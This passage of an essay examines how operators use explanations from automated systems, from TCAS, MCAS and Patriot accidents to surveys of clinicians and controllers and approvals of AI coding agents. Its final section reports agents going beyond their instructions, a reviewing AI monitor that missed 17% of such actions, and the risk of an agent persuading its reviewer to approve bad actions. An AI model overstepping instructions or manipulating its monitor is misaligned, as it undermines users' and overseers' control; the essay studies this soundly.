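Even so, pilots do not always obey TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, analysed radar data from the Boston area. Only 13% of the pilots' responses were as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed, while 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker. The other 24% were in the wrong direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided the command was unnecessary. A weakness of commands without explanations is that a pilot who disagrees cannot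 find out what TCAS has taken into account. The danger is greatest when the aircraft she can see is not the one TCAS is avoiding.

A rule of always obeying suits TCAS because the system does one job, has only a few possible commands and is usually right. The mist drone's operator could not rely on that rule, because she is there to catch false detections.

### Why accidents cannot show that an explanation would have worked

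Two other flights make it unclear whether knowing about MCAS would have saved the Lion Air passengers. The evening before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not know about MCAS either, but they turned off the two switches and landed safely. In March 2019, after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had a similar failure. They used the switches too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they struggled to trim it by hand, and all 157 people on board died.

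One crew survived without the explanation, and another died after the manufacturer had published it. This doesn't show that the information was useless, because the flights also differed in speed, altitude and the number of people in the cockpit (the crew that landed safely had a third pilot). We can infer little from one flight about what would have happened with a different display.

Inquiries investigate decisions that ended badly, not the days when a crew saw the same display and chose correctly, so they have no comparison group. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important reading stand out more to them than it did to the crew. On the *Vincennes*, that reading was a number on a small screen, shown during a gun battle.

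The Ministry of Defence listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, including the rules of engagement, the missing codes and the route back to base. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Changing any one of several factors might have saved the aircraft, so we can't tell from its loss whether the explanation was the one to change. For the friendly-fire incidents as a group, the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

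A display that prevents one accident might also cause another. A Patriot crew that hesitated over every classification would not have shot down the Tornado, but might have let a real missile through. To compare the two risks, researchers need to run tests with both real threats and harmless aircraft, like the TADMUS experiment, and count both kinds of error.

### What ambulance crews and air traffic controllers ask for

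Before an accident happens, people who do urgent work can say what they would want from a system. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians about AI tools they might use in future. Nineteen worried about accuracy, and 15 worried that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. Four thought AI could take too long to use, especially if they had to check its answers against another source.

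Crew members already spend effort checking what they hear. Nineteen said that information gets distorted on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One had answered calls about abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. An AI that made a diagnosis from the dispatcher's notes would inherit such errors, so a crew would need to know where each fact came from. "Caller reports abdominal pain" is therefore safer than "abdominal pain", and it is only two words longer.

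Hou and colleagues recommend showing the reasons for a diagnosis as a short list of signs, such as fever and low blood pressure for sepsis, and the system's confidence. But on the most urgent calls, they want AI to collect data silently and ask nothing of the crew. As support, they say clinicians rarely imagined using AI while assessing and treating patients. This seems inconsistent with their own table, where nearly all the uses that participants proposed apply to those stages, including dose calculations and reminders of the next protocol step.

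The clinicians' wishes are consistent if they want help at the busiest moments without having to operate anything. Almost all their current equipment requires their eyes and hands, but many of the proposed tools could speak instead.

The interviewers had asked participants to imagine an AI that was always accurate, which probably explains why participants proposed tools to check people's work but none to help people check the AI's. The interviews are therefore a better guide to when clinicians want help than to what they would need in order to reject bad advice.

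Nine of the clinicians also said that people under pressure fall back on their training. This favours the TCAS approach, in which a short message triggers a practised response. A new explanation that requires reasoning from first principles would reach people when they are least able to reason that way.

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust in Automated ATM* (Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos, 2021) reports a survey of 34 aviation experts, including air traffic controllers, consultants and software developers. They preferred explanations that gave the main factors behind a solution, specific examples and visuals. They also wanted to know why a system performs well or badly and in what situations it is likely to fail.

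More than a third of respondents were most comfortable with automation that carries out a sequence of actions while a person monitors it and can interrupt. That role leaves the controller the least time to read explanations. Yet respondents' trust did not depend on whether the system was for planning hours ahead or for immediate decisions. This may be because they answered the questionnaire without any traffic to control.

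People may not use the information they ask for. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study usually did without the fuller display when they had the choice, but they were not the people who had asked for more detail. The TADMUS officers are a closer comparison because the same people rated the list of evidence as valuable but spent most of their time looking at other panels.

The officers may still have been right about the list's value. An officer might need it once in a mission, for the one aircraft whose data conflict. A designer could reasonably keep the list one touch away and use the main screen for altitude and distance. Training can teach operators when a system is likely to fail, which the survey respondents wanted to know and the Patriot crews most needed to know.

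### Approving a software agent's actions

People who use AI coding agents make small approval decisions many times a day. The agent proposes to run a command or change a file, often with a short description of the purpose, and waits for permission. The user usually has no deadline, but the work stops until she answers, so she has a reason to answer quickly.

The AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its requests. This figure can't show whether users read the requests. Two users could each approve 93 out of 100 requests, 5 of which are harmful. A careful user might reject all 5 harmful requests and 2 harmless ones, while a user who rejected 7 at random would let through more than 4 of the 5 harmful requests on average.

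Developers can be much more selective about finished work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers for the research organisation METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code that AI tools generated, and 75% said that they read every line of it. They knew their projects well, and the tools they used are now old. They were also judging code they would be responsible for, whereas a permission request concerns one step on the way to it. Still, the difference suggests that a high approval rate for small steps does not simply mean that people never check AI's work.

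Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. A turn in the report is one stretch of work the agent does before returning control to the user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent has automatic approval for everything | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

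More experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicted this change. But people who keep using the agent for hundreds of sessions may have differed from the others from the start. They may also interrupt more because an agent that no longer stops for permission can't be corrected midway in any other way.

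The most common reason for interrupting, in about a third of cases, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. These users were clearly following the work, but the records do not show whether the agent's stated reason, the command itself or a change in a file alerted them. The records also do not show how many mistakes passed without an interruption. A developer could test whether people read the reasons by recording how long each request stays on the screen and occasionally inserting a harmless request whose description does not match its command.

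Developers have meanwhile tried to reduce how often agents ask users for permission. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its agent to a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Users might pay more attention to the remaining requests, because a larger share of them would matter, but the 84% figure doesn't measure whether they do.

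In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's own test, the reviewing model missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The reviewing model sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic left out so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into approving a bad action. People can be persuaded in the same way, as Marusich and colleagues found with written narratives. For a risky command, it may therefore be better to show the user the command and what it would change first, and give the agent's reason only after the user has looked at them.
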